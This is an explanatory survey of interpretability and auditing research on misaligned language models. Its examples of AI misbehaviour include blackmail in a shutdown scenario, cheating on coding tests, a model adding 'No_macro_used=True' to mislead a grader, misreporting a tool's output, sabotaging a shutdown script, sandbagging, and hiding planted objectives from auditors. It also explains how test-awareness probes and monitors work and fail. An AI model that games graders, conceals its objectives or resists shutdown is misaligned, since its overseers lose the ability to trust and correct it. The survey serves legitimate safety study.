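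Wang and colleagues repaired GPT-4o by training it on good examples, without using the toxic persona feature. After 35 steps of four examples each, misalignment had fallen to 0.1% with secure code and 0.5% with correct health advice.

### One persona or several?

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, accept that narrow training spreads but doubt that a general evil persona explains it. They ran the training prompts through each model before fine-tuning, averaged the activations, and measured how far each test prompt was from that average. The closer a prompt was, the more evil the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be. The rank correlation between distance and evil averaged −0.73 (−1 would be a perfect inverse relationship) across 12 combinations of model and dataset. Models that were only told to act evil showed no such consistent pattern. The form of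 the data also mattered, since rewriting bad advice as code, or insecure code as advice, roughly halved the misalignment on average.

Their most worrying result for developers is that an attempted repair can make a model more misaligned. A model fine-tuned on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.5% of the time. Ablating a misalignment direction found in that model reduced the rate to 1.3%. Ablating a direction found in a copy fine-tuned on insecure code instead raised the rate to 15.3%.

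The two teams used different models and ways of finding directions, so their results may be compatible. Wang and colleagues found the toxic persona feature in all their misaligned models, but the insecure-code models had the most unusual mix of features and behaviours. A persona may be part of the mechanism, and the training data may determine when it appears. A direction that repairs one model needs testing before anyone uses it on another.

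### Persona vectors

A developer who already knows which trait to look for does not need a sparse autoencoder. Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced a simpler tool, the persona vector, in 2025. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025) describe how to compute one for "evil" in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*:

1. Write one instruction that tells the model to be evil and another that tells it to be helpful.
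2. Ask the same questions under both instructions. Keep the questions for which a second model judges that both instructions worked.
3. Average the activations at one layer over the tokens of each answer, then over all the answers of each kind.
4. Subtract the helpful average from the evil average.

In symbols, the vector is

*e* = mean(*h*⁺) − mean(*h*⁻)

where *h*⁺ comes from the evil answers and *h*⁻ from the helpful ones. To measure how evil a new activation *h* is, researchers project it onto the vector:

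score = (*h* · *e*) / ‖*e*‖

Here ‖*e*‖ is the length of *e*. Suppose a layer has two numbers, and two evil answers have average activations of (5, 4) and (3, 6). The helpful answers to the same questions have (2, 1) and (0, 1). The evil average is (4, 5) and the helpful average is (1, 1), so *e* is (3, 4), with a length of 5. The helpful average scores (3 + 4)/5 = 1.4 and the evil average scores (12 + 20)/5 = 6.4.

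Chen and colleagues proposed using these scores to monitor a model for drift. If the activation for some question is (2, 1) before fine-tuning and (5, 2) afterwards, the score has risen from 2 to 4.6, about half the distance between helpful and evil. They also proposed using the scores to flag data before training. If a dataset's answer to that question has an activation of (4, 3), it scores 4.8, compared with 2 for the model's own answer. Training on many such answers would probably push the model towards the trait.

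Usable persona vectors appear early in a model's training. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports an "evil" vector that changed the behaviour of a small open model after it had trained on 12.6 billion tokens of text, long before its training as an assistant. This fits the idea that fine-tuning strengthens characters a model has already learned.

### Steering during training, or better data?

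Developers can also add the evil vector while the model trains and remove it afterwards, a method called preventative steering. In the example, suppose bad data would push the activation from (2, 1) to (5, 5). Adding (3, 4) during training already produces (5, 5), so training doesn't have to change the weights in that direction. When the developer removes the vector, the activation returns to (2, 1).

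Another version uses only text. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) found that adding the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training data, then leaving it out after training, substantially reduced emergent misalignment in three settings.

Kaczér and colleagues compared both methods with the plain alternative of mixing in good data. They tried random good examples and a more careful selection. For the selection, they measured each example's loss, which is high when a model finds the text unlikely, and gave the example this score:

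*s* = (*L*(misaligned) − *L*(aligned)) / *L*(aligned)

The team also added a small constant to the denominator to avoid extreme values. If an answer has a loss of 1.8 for misaligned models and 1.0 for the aligned one, it scores 0.8. A misaligned model would be unlikely to give a high-scoring answer, so training on such answers should work against the bad persona. The team left out refusals because they had made the trained model less coherent. Good examples equal to 5% of the original data were enough.

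The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers to general questions after a small model trained on each of four bad datasets:

| Protection during training | Code | Legal | Medical | Security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0 | 25.3 | 19.8 | 26.3 |
| Inoculation prompt | 1.9 | 16.5 | 9.8 | 17.9 |
| Random good examples | 0.6 | 2.3 | 4.4 | 1.4 |
| Selected good examples | 0.3 | 0.8 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
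| Evil persona vector | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 1.8 |

The persona vector reduced misalignment by 97% on average, and the selected examples reduced it by 94%. Each figure comes from a single run, so the difference means little. The persona vector also kept answers more coherent, but it often stopped the model from learning the narrow task, while the selected examples did not.

The evil vector interfered much more with reinforcement learning. Ordinary reinforcement learning raised a small model's accuracy on mathematical word problems from 66% to 91%. With the evil vector added at low strength, accuracy stayed at 66%, and at the strength used in the main experiments it fell to 38%. With 5% good examples mixed in instead, accuracy still reached 91%. Kaczér and colleagues concluded that carefully selected data was the best protection overall, though selecting the examples requires training misaligned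 models first.

In ordinary fine-tuning, preventative steering does little harm to general ability. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (Tang, Murillo and colleagues, 2026) tested a range of steering strengths on three models, and scores on a broad knowledge test never varied by more than 2.1 percentage points within a series of strengths. But steering one model with a hallucination vector had the side effect of cutting how often it complied with harmful requests from 91% to 6%, while its hallucination score stayed at 70% or more. Training on the hallucination data had apparently weakened the model's refusals, and steering may have undone some of that damage.

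This side effect was welcome, but others were not. A sycophancy vector raised the same model's compliance with unsafe requests from 42% to 59% on one benchmark, though the model did slightly better on another. A developer who checked only general ability and the target trait would have missed these changes.

Steering a model away from an unwanted trait may also not produce the behavior the developer wants. *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026) tested whether models push back when users deserve it. Steering against sycophancy raised the rate of warranted pushback only from 16% to 20%. Steering with a direction derived from examples of constructive pushback raised it to 39%, but also raised unwarranted pushback from 1% to 5%.

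### Misalignment that better data hides

A model can pass the usual tests and still misbehave when a prompt resembles the bad data, which also weakens the case for good data. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip instead of a road trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned.

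Mixing insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations had a similar result. Even when insecure code made up 90% of the data, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of standard questions. The rate was 25% when the researchers told it to format its answers as Python code. With the same instruction, the rate was 22% for a model whose data was only 20% insecure code. When training on insecure code was followed by training on up to 10,000 good examples, coding cues could still bring out some misalignment. OpenAI's quick repair may therefore have been less complete than its test suggested.

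*An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason for caution. A model trained on risky financial advice seemed to recover after just 40 examples of safe advice. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and when the team matched their lengths, the rapid recovery largely disappeared. The study covered one model and mainly one subject, so it does not refute OpenAI's result, but it shows how easily an irrelevant difference in the data can make a model look repaired. Overall scores can also mislead, since *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) found that models with similar misalignment rates can behave badly in quite different ways.

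Activations may help developers find bad behaviour that remains after training on good data. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) examined models trained with an inoculation prompt. Some later prompts brought back the suppressed behaviour, and the effect was stronger when their activations were closer to those for the inoculation prompt. Similarity between activations predicted the effect better than similarity between the texts. A developer could use it to decide which prompts to test first.

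### Desperation, calm and blackmail

Persona vectors represent lasting traits, but a model's behaviour can also change within one conversation. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) looked for directions that might explain this. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words. For each emotion, they averaged the activations over its stories and subtracted the average over all emotions. They also removed the main activation patterns from emotionally neutral text.

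The resulting emotion vectors respond to more than emotional words. When a user reported taking a painkiller, the "afraid" vector became more active as the researchers raised the dose to dangerous levels, changing only the number of milligrams in the sentence.

The team then ran the earlier blackmail test, with the email assistant and the executive's affair, on an early version of Sonnet 4.5, because the released one recognises the test too often to attempt blackmail. In one scenario, the model blackmailed the executive in 22% of runs. The researchers steered it at a strength equal to 5% of the typical size of its activations:

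| Steering | Blackmail rate |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| More "desperate" | 72% |
| Less "desperate" | 0% |
| More "calm" | 0% |
| Less "calm" | 66% |

These effects are too specific to result from general disruption of the model. They also don't depend only on whether an emotion is pleasant, because "happy" and "sad" both reduced blackmail. Reducing "nervous" increased it, and the model expressed fewer moral doubts. At twice the strength, reducing "calm" often made the model email the whole company about the affair. The researchers did not count this as blackmail, so a lower blackmail rate is not always an improvement.

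Steering the model towards "desperate" also made it cheat more. On seven coding tasks whose tests no honest solution could pass, the model cheated about 5% of the time with strong steering against "desperate" and about 70% of the time with strong steering towards it. In one example, the steered model's written reasoning showed no sign of desperation, so a person reading it would not have found this cause.

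Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a summary of the research, suggests monitoring these vectors for early signs of misbehaviour. The steering results make this plausible, but the evidence that the vectors predict blackmail comes from only six versions of the prompt. The summary also suggests choosing training text that shows people staying composed under pressure.

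The researchers call these patterns "functional emotions" and don't claim that the model feels anything. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) finds only partial support even for the functional claim. Human emotions reorganise attention, motivation and the speed of decisions, and the paper finds no such reorganisation in Claude. The blackmail results don't depend on this disagreement, because they concern only what happens when researchers change the activations.

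Steering a model towards "calm", "happy" or "loving" also made it more sycophantic, so making a model permanently calmer would have a drawback. In one test, a frightened user believed their paintings predicted disasters. Without steering, the model politely suggested coincidence and a way to check. When steered towards "loving", it called the paintings a gift and encouraged the user to paint happier scenes.

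## Blind tests of finding a planted objective

The researchers who studied persona and emotion directions knew which misbehaviour they were trying to explain. Someone auditing a new model doesn't know what is wrong with it, or whether anything is. Blind tests, called auditing games, imitate that situation. One team plants a flaw in a model, and investigators who haven't been told what it is try to find it. The investigators can't just look for what they expect, and the first team can mark their answer because it knows what the flaw is.

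### A model that exploits its graders

In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran an auditing game that several later studies have reused. They gave a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku an objective that ordinary training might produce. Developers often train a model using a reward model, a second model that scores answers in place of a person. A model that learns the reward model's quirks can get high scores for answers that nobody wants.

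Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe two stages of training. In the first, the model learned from synthetic documents about an invented Oxford study, which listed 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share. Some were harmless, such as a liking for chocolate in recipes, but others were not, such as a dislike of advice to see a doctor. In the second stage, the model learned to act on 47 of these preferences and to conceal this. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, built a similar model from Llama 3.3 70B and also left five preferences out of the second stage. Their model acted on those five too, which suggests that it had learned a general aim and not just a list of habits.

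Four teams investigated the original model without knowing its objective. Three of them had its weights and samples of its training data, according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive*, and found the objective. The fourth team, which didn't have the data, failed to find it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, concludes that success relied heavily on the data.

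This makes it hard to tell how much the explainability methods contributed. The contest's sparse autoencoder had been trained on the synthetic documents. In later tests, AI agents could win with an autoencoder trained on those documents but failed with one trained on text that excluded them. The autoencoder may therefore have served mostly as a way to search the training data. An investigator finds a feature that is active when the model behaves oddly, looks up the texts that activate it most, and reads about the Oxford study. This still helps someone who can't guess the right search term, but it requires access to the data.

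Sheshadri and colleagues tried a standard autoencoder that had not been trained on the documents. One feature was active when their model added unnecessary decimal places, recommended films or encouraged people to vote, and when it read text about the Oxford study. But in the original Llama model, this feature mainly responded to chemistry and other technical subjects. The researchers knew what they were looking for, and they are unsure whether the feature would have helped a team that did not.

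Questioning the model was not much easier. Marks and colleagues had some success with two methods. When they made the model write the user's next message, 1.2% of samples mentioned the biases, and when they made it complete a text about "the assistant" in the third person, 11.4% did. In the replication, both methods almost always failed once the model had learned to conceal its objective.

Human teams can play a game like this only once, because afterwards they know the answer, but AI agents can start afresh repeatedly. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that an agent with interpretability tools and a search tool for the training data solved the game 13% of the time, and 42% when another program combined the findings of many agents. These rates may be too high, because the developers had used the same game to improve the agent.

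### How a natural language autoencoder works

Both halves of a natural language autoencoder, the verbalizer and the reconstructor, start as copies of the model under study. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rescale each activation *h* to a length of 1 and insert it into a fixed prompt in place of a token. The verbalizer then writes a description of up to about 500 tokens, and the reconstructor uses only this text to produce a guess, *ĥ*, at the original. The average squared distance between *h* and *ĥ*, over many activations, is the reconstruction loss:

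*L* = average of ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖²

An untrained verbalizer writes nonsense, because it has never had to read an activation as if it were a word. To give training a warm start, the researchers had Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and list what a language model would probably be "thinking about" at the end of each one. They then trained the verbalizer to produce these lists from the activations, and the reconstructor to produce the activations from the lists.

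Reinforcement learning then rewards the verbalizer for smaller errors, while the reconstructor learns to use the descriptions better. A penalty limits how far the verbalizer's writing drifts from its earlier style. The loss itself doesn't require readable English, and in some early runs without the warm start, the text became garbled even as the reconstructions improved.

The researchers report progress as the fraction of variance explained, which compares the loss with the error from always guessing the average activation *h̄*:

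FVE = 1 − *L* / (average of ‖*h* − *h̄*‖²)

Suppose there are only two activations, (1, 0) and (0, 1). Their average is (0.5, 0.5), which is a squared distance of 0.5 from each. If the reconstructor produces (0.96, 0.28) for the first and (0.28, 0.96) for the second, each squared error is 0.04² + 0.28² = 0.08. The score is then 1 − 0.08/0.5 = 0.84. Real systems scored 0.3 to 0.4 after the warm start alone, about half their final scores.

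The two parts could have developed a private code, in which words carry information that a human reader would miss. To check, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their paragraphs and translated them into French. The scores fell only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the text.

### Winning without the training data

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then had AI agents audit the contest model. They chose Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the auditor because it did not know about the original paper. An agent succeeded if its report established that the model knew its odd habits were documented biases of reward models. The researchers trained both the natural language autoencoder and a new sparse autoencoder on general text that did not include the Oxford documents.

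Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that agents without access to the training data found the planted objective 12 to 15% of the time when they had the natural language autoencoder. Without it, they succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical success, the agent asked for a recipe and got one with chocolate, and the verbalizer's descriptions of the reply mentioned "known reward model biases". The sparse autoencoder had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for the idea that connected this habit to the model's others.

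The natural language autoencoder again raised the agents' success rate when they could search all the training data. It didn't help when they could search only the data from the first stage, because they soon found the Oxford documents by searching for "reward model". Agents did better with this smaller collection than with all the data, because those with all the data mostly searched the later stages, where they expected the problem to be. The sparse autoencoder did not reliably help in any of these conditions.

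This is good evidence that the method can find something its users do not know. A rate of 12 to 15% is low for a single audit, but a developer can run many audits, which helps if someone can tell the right report from the wrong ones. But the people who built the tool were not blind. They took activations from a layer where earlier work had found a feature for reward-model bias. When they used a later layer, the descriptions named individual biases but not their common cause. With an unfamiliar model, nobody would know in advance which layer to use.

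### False statements in the descriptions

Even when a description gets the theme of a text right, it often gets details wrong. For one passage on Korean historical records, the verbalizer named a chronicle that the passage never mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that true statements were more likely than false ones to recur at neighbouring tokens. They therefore look for repeated themes, check details against the text, and try to confirm important findings with another method. On average, deleting a true statement also damages the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but this can't settle whether any single statement is true.

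*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested four verbalizers that Anthropic had released for open models. The source text contradicted or did not support between 76% and 93% of their statements. In one example, the text had just given a singer's real name, Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description correctly indicated that the last clause gave someone's real name, but it quoted the name as "Kristopher Ellis", "Scott Gellell" and "Tracy Ellzell".

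Yet the descriptions were informative enough that another model, reading only a description, could pick the true continuation of the text from ten candidates at least 96% of the time. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that both can be true because a description only has to identify the activation, and it can do that without describing it correctly. For example, a verbalizer might write "King Jungjong" whenever a text concerns the Korean court. The reconstructor would learn what the phrase stands for and rebuild the activation well, even if most of the texts never mention that king.

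An independent version of the method supports the same conclusion. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that Chalnev, who developed this version, found that its descriptions identified the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. But simple probes classified the same activations better.

More training does not solve the problem. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false statements stayed roughly flat. Lek and colleagues retrained the system on three open models and found that false statements and writing faults increased as reconstruction improved. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) tested a version for the small open model Qwen3-8B on several auditing tasks. All scores rose during the first 100 rounds of reinforcement learning, but some then stalled or fell while the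 reconstructions kept improving.

Bazzani and Mossing had more success when they added a short phase at the end of training, in which a judge rewarded true statements about the text and penalised false ones. This made the descriptions much more accurate and did little harm otherwise. When they used the judge throughout training, the descriptions became vague.

A judge can check a description's statements about the text, but not its statements about what the model is thinking, which auditors need most. To test those, researchers can edit the description and steer the model with the difference between the original and edited versions, as in the rabbit experiment. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 for an odd number, but included a line of code in its instructions that rewarded even ones. The model usually gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. When they changed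 "reward" to "penalty" in the description, steering with the resulting direction made the model give odd numbers much more often than steering with a random direction did. This supports the description, though the original behaviour was fragile and did not reproduce through Anthropic's public interface.

Another baseline is reading the text itself. Qwen3-8B was better at guessing a writer's native language or a book's period from descriptions of its own activations than from the text, so the descriptions revealed information that the model could not report. Claude Opus 4.8, a far stronger model, did much better than Qwen from the text alone. An auditor with a strong model may therefore not need the activations for this kind of information.

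### Asking questions of activations

An activation oracle answers an investigator's questions about a model's activations, unlike a natural language autoencoder, which describes them without being given a question. The oracles in *Activation Oracles* learned from about a million examples of three kinds: questions about instructions the model had received, yes-or-no questions about a text, and requests for the words just before or after the activations.

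Karvonen, Chua and colleagues tested the oracles on models that other researchers had trained to keep secrets. In one set, each model gave hints about a secret word but never said it. The oracle found the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. Other models followed a coded instruction without revealing it, and the oracle identified the instruction 59% of the time, compared with 52%. But on one of the three kinds of secret, the oracle did worse than a method that did not look inside the model. In the best such method, researchers had the model write the user's message, starting with words like "The secret is".

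*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) points out that oracles are hard to evaluate because they might reconstruct the nearby text from the activations and answer from that, which would add nothing to reading the text. One of Karvonen's tests ruled this out by training models on facts about invented people and then showing them only a person's name. Oracles for open models named the right favourite food, sport and so on about 14% of the time, compared with 5% for untrained ones. Oracles can therefore recover some knowledge that is not in the text, though not reliably.

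The oracles also guess when they have no basis for an answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles and found that rewording a question could change the scores by about 10%. They give more weight to descriptions an oracle produces unprompted, because a question suggests an answer. For instance, an oracle asked whether a model is hiding something can easily guess "yes".

### AuditBench

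One contest with one model can't show which tools work in general. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) therefore built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, a secret preference for Russia's interests, or scepticism about AI regulation. They planted each behaviour in some models with example conversations and in others with documents describing it. They then trained each model not to confess, using either a weaker or a stronger method.

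The investigator was an AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model, and the researchers gave it one extra tool at a time. It made ten guesses at the end of each run, and one correct guess was enough. These are some of the success rates across all the models:

| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Completing raw text, with a helper | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages, with a helper | 53.2% |
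| Fixing the first words of the reply, with a helper | 51.6% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The helper was another model that wrote many varied prompts and ran them all. Without it, the same three techniques did no better than ordinary chat, partly because the agent rarely used them well. Honesty steering hurt the agent's results because steered models often admitted to faults they did not have, and the agent wasted time investigating them.

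Tools that used the model's internals helped mainly with the easiest targets, which had learned from documents and were trained less strongly not to confess. Five such tools raised the average success rate on these targets from 40.2% to 46.9%. Activation oracles were among the best, while sparse autoencoders added little overall. On models trained more strongly not to confess, the five tools did slightly worse on average than chat alone.

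Finding the planted scepticism about AI regulation was one of the clearest successes. On one of the easier models, the agent found it in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, 8 with a sparse autoencoder and 14 with an activation oracle. But with two of the prompting tools that used a helper, it succeeded in 15. For a model that gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers, none of the internal tools helped, while having the model write the user's messages worked in 15 of 16 runs. In those messages, the users said they worked at Anthropic, so the agent knew what to test.

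Ordinary chat was often enough to detect behaviours such as flattery, which appear in many replies. In other cases the tools produced good evidence, but the agent could not interpret it. One model cheated on programming problems by writing the expected test answers into its code. The sparse autoencoder showed features for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. A more capable agent might have made the connection, so the benchmark measures the agent's skill as well as the tools. It does not include natural language autoencoders, which came later.

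### Do planted flaws resemble real ones?

Planted flaws are probably easier to find in some ways than flaws from ordinary training, which may be more diffuse. Researchers usually create planted flaws with brief training on one subject, which tends to leave a small, readable trace in the activations. The contest model had also been trained on documents that named and explained its objective, so a verbalizer that started as a copy of that model had already learned words for it. A model that slowly learned to please its graders might not have learned words to describe that objective.

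In other ways planted flaws may be harder to find, because researchers deliberately train the models to conceal them. These training choices matter a lot. In AuditBench, the average success rate across tools was 51.3% for the easiest group of models and 22.2% for the hardest, although the planted behaviours were the same. Sheshadri and colleagues do not know which group is most like future commercial models, and recommend testing tools on every group.

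In most of these tests, the investigator also knows that there is something to find. Every AuditBench model has a flaw, so the success rates don't show how often a tool would raise a false alarm about a sound model. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, included sound models in a blind test. They trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work and mixed them with two they had not trained to do so. A human auditor, helped by an automated agent that tested only behaviour, classified all five correctly within two hours. The agent's own summaries and scores pointed to only one of the three saboteurs.

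Those saboteurs had not learned to hide. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) trained models to conceal their abilities under certain conditions. Investigators could not reliably identify these models, even though they could study the models' internals and train them further.

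## Examining commercial models before release and after incidents

Developers have begun to use explainability methods to examine commercial models before release and after incidents, such as a model breaking into a real company's database. Unlike in an auditing game, where one team knows the right answer, nobody knows in advance what these examinations should find. Most of the published examples come from Anthropic, which reports many of them in system cards, documents that describe how it tested each new model.

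### Does the model think this is a test?

Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025, did better than earlier Claude models on tests for misaligned behaviour. It also often said that it seemed to be in a test. The better scores could therefore mean that the model had improved, or only that it had learned to recognise tests. Anthropic's researchers looked for the internal representations behind these remarks and suppressed them, and the model then misbehaved somewhat more. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda put this work first among the case studies that had influenced his team at Google DeepMind.

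Counting a model's remarks about being tested misses the cases where it recognises a test but doesn't mention it. To find those, researchers need to examine the model's activations, for example with a simple probe. They subtract the activation for a control prompt from the activation for a matched prompt stating that the model is being tested, much as they would to compute a persona vector. This gives them a direction, and they score other conversations by projecting their activations onto it. But the score can also rise when a conversation is merely about testing.

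A verbalizer's description can sometimes separate these cases. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues applied their natural language autoencoder to Claude Opus 4.6. They picked 50 random tokens from the model's replies in each transcript, had the verbalizer describe the activation at each one, and had another model judge whether the description referred to a test. "This is a safety evaluation context" counted, but a mention of an Indian chemistry exam format did not, because it only described the kind of question. They classified a transcript as showing test awareness if at least one description counted. Two of the researchers judged 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the automatic judge on 97% of them.

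This method marked more than 5% of the transcripts on 10 of 16 tests. On 7 of those 10, the model never wrote that it might be in a test. The blackmail test was the only one where the model wrote this in more than 5% of transcripts. On some benchmarks, the descriptions included the benchmark's name. The method marked only 2 of 50 transcripts (4%) of Anthropic staff using Claude Code, the company's coding tool, and both were conversations about designing tests. The rates were also low, though not zero, for ordinary user traffic.

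The team treated about 4% as background noise. But with only 50 transcripts, the true rate could plausibly be from 0.5% to 14%, so a test with a rate just above 5% may not differ from ordinary use. The rates also depend heavily on how many tokens are sampled from each transcript. If each description had an independent 1% chance of mentioning a test by mistake, sampling 50 descriptions per transcript would flag about 40% of transcripts.

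The method can also miss much of a model's awareness that it is being tested. On the blackmail test, it found this awareness less often than the model wrote about it, apparently because 50 tokens are a small part of a reply of thousands. The descriptions did not mention a test even right next to a written remark about being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore use the rates only to compare tests or conditions, not to estimate how often the model thinks it is in a test.

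To check that the comparisons were meaningful, they had Claude rewrite the prompts of 11 tests to make them more realistic. For example, a multiple-choice chemistry question became a message from someone who had just made a compound in the laboratory and wanted to identify it. Measured awareness fell or stayed the same on all 11 tests, though several of the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

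A baseline that takes much less compute is to ask the model afterwards whether the conversation came from a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues prefer the verbalizer because the question may lead the model to connect clues it had not connected while working, and because a deceptive model could lie. These are good reasons, but they do not show that the verbalizer is more accurate. The verbalizer takes more compute because it writes about 500 tokens for every activation, and the team considers it impractical to describe every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens.

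### Suppressing the suspicion

Researchers can also suppress evaluation awareness by subtracting the direction used in the probe from the model's activations at every layer. At a strength of −0.1, the subtracted vector is a tenth as long as the model's average activation at its middle layer.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues steered Opus 4.6 at strengths of 0.1 and −0.1 on six tests. Measured awareness rose and fell as expected on all six. They also re-examined nine alignment tests from the pre-release audit. Six had almost no awareness to suppress. On the other three, both the written remarks and the verbalizer's measure declined steadily as suppression increased.

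The fall in the verbalizer's measure is weaker evidence than it seems. Steering changes the activations that the verbalizer describes, so some of the fall would happen even if the model's suspicion had no effect on its behavior. The fall in written remarks and the experiment with realistic prompts do not have this problem.

Suppression matters to developers because it can change how a model behaves. In the earlier experiment on Sonnet 4.5, ablating words such as "fake" and "fictional" raised the rate of attempted blackmail from zero to 7%. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6 includes a chapter on the same approach, with steered versions of its automated audits, tests of deception and sycophancy, and a test of biology knowledge. It concludes that the model misbehaved at an overall rate comparable to Opus 4.5's, and that none of the increases in specific areas were serious enough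 to affect the decision to release it.

The steered result may not show how the model behaves when nobody is testing it. Removing the idea of a test puts the model into an artificial state that it might never reach by itself, rather than making it treat the scenario as ordinary use. The steering direction may also contain more than evaluation awareness, since a prompt about testing could make a model more careful or suspicious in general. On the blackmail test, one description of Opus 4.6's activations read "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". A model needs to notice manipulation in ordinary use too, so suppressing this thought could make it behave worse than it ever would with real users. The scenario, which involves an affair and an imminent shutdown, also remains unusual even if the model doesn't find it suspicious.

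Suppression works better as a stress test. If a model still behaves well under suppression, its good behaviour probably does not depend only on recognising the test. If it behaves worse, some of its good behaviour depended on whatever the steering removed. Google DeepMind's interpretability team also recommends steering, because making tests more realistic will probably stop working as models get better at recognising them, and steering has different weaknesses.

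Suppressing a feature can have the opposite of the expected effect. When researchers suppressed features for security risk in a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, the model became more aggressive. A plausible explanation is that a model uses such features to recognise danger and hold back. Similarly, in the emotion experiments, making the model less "nervous" made blackmail more common.

### Three diagnoses

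Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic or Spanish. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined one transcript for each language and counted how often the verbalizer's descriptions mentioned that language. The descriptions mentioned it long before the model switched to it, and hardly mentioned other foreign languages. The Russian transcript involved someone drinking vodka, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed the drink to champagne.

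The model seemed to focus heavily on the user's "real" first language. The researchers wondered whether someone had translated the prompts of some foreign-language training examples into English but left the answers in the original language. A model trained on such pairs would learn to detect faint signs that the user's first language wasn't English. The researchers searched the training data and found examples of this kind.

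This is the best of the system-card diagnoses, because it was confirmed by the training data rather than by another reading of the activations. The developers also learned from it what to repair. An engineer who had guessed the cause could have searched the data without access to the model's internals, but the descriptions were useful because they suggested that guess. They also helped the team trace another fault, in which the model kept writing 48 as the answer to a mathematics problem although its calculations gave 24. The team had suspected that the model had memorised the problem with a wrong answer.

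In the second case, Opus 4.6 misreported a tool's output. The user asked it to do a simple calculation with a code tool, which the researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model reported 491 and did not mention that the tool had returned a different answer.

The misreported result could be deception or something more like stubbornness. According to the verbalizer's descriptions, the model had already worked out 491 before it called the tool, and it referred back to that number when it answered. An attribution graph supported this account. A feature for numbers ending in 91 was active while the model read the problem, and it affected the final answer more strongly than the feature for the tool's 92. Words about deception appeared in the descriptions only at the token where the model misreported the result. The researchers concluded that the model had noticed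 the discrepancy at that point and had not planned to deceive.

The attribution graph is good evidence for where the number came from. The conclusion about planning is less certain because it depends on what the verbalizer's output omitted. In the blackmail test, the output omitted even suspicions that the model was writing down at that moment.

In the third case, which involves Mythos Preview, the transcript itself contained a false statement. The model was told to complete a task without using macros, which are stored sequences of commands, but it used one and added the line "No_macro_used=True" to its script. According to the verbalizer, the model was thinking about how its work would be graded and saw the line as a way to mislead the grader, though it wrote none of this in the transcript.

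The internal evidence added a motive, which is harder to check than a misplaced number. In the odd-number experiment, the researchers tested a similar description in Opus 4.6 and found that changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description changed the model's answers. This result makes the reading of Mythos Preview more credible, but the experiment used a different model in a much simpler situation.

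### Confused or scheming?

When a model actually does something harmful, its developer's response should depend on why it did so. Google DeepMind's team gives the example of a model that adds a security hole to monitoring code. If the model was confused, the developer can correct the instructions or the training and carry on. If it was working against its developer, the developer has to respond much more drastically and will need strong evidence to persuade others. The team thinks explainability suits this task because investigators only have to explain one incident, not prove that the whole model is safe.

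In 2025 Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, reported that several models had sabotaged a script meant to shut them down partway through a series of tasks. Some people took this as a sign of self-preservation. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind investigated the behaviour in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025), their team's first attempt at such an investigation, without needing to examine activations. They read Gemini 2.5 Pro's chain of thought, which was mostly about finishing its assigned tasks. When they reworded the instructions to say that allowing the shutdown took priority over the tasks, the resistance disappeared.

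This is strong evidence that conflicting instructions caused the behaviour, and it came from the two simplest methods. The result also helps explain why *A pragmatic vision for interpretability*, from the same team, recommends starting with simple methods. Google DeepMind describes this as an easier problem to study because the model's written reasoning pointed to the right answer. A model whose written reasoning was deceptive would be harder to investigate this way.

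### Break-ins during security tests

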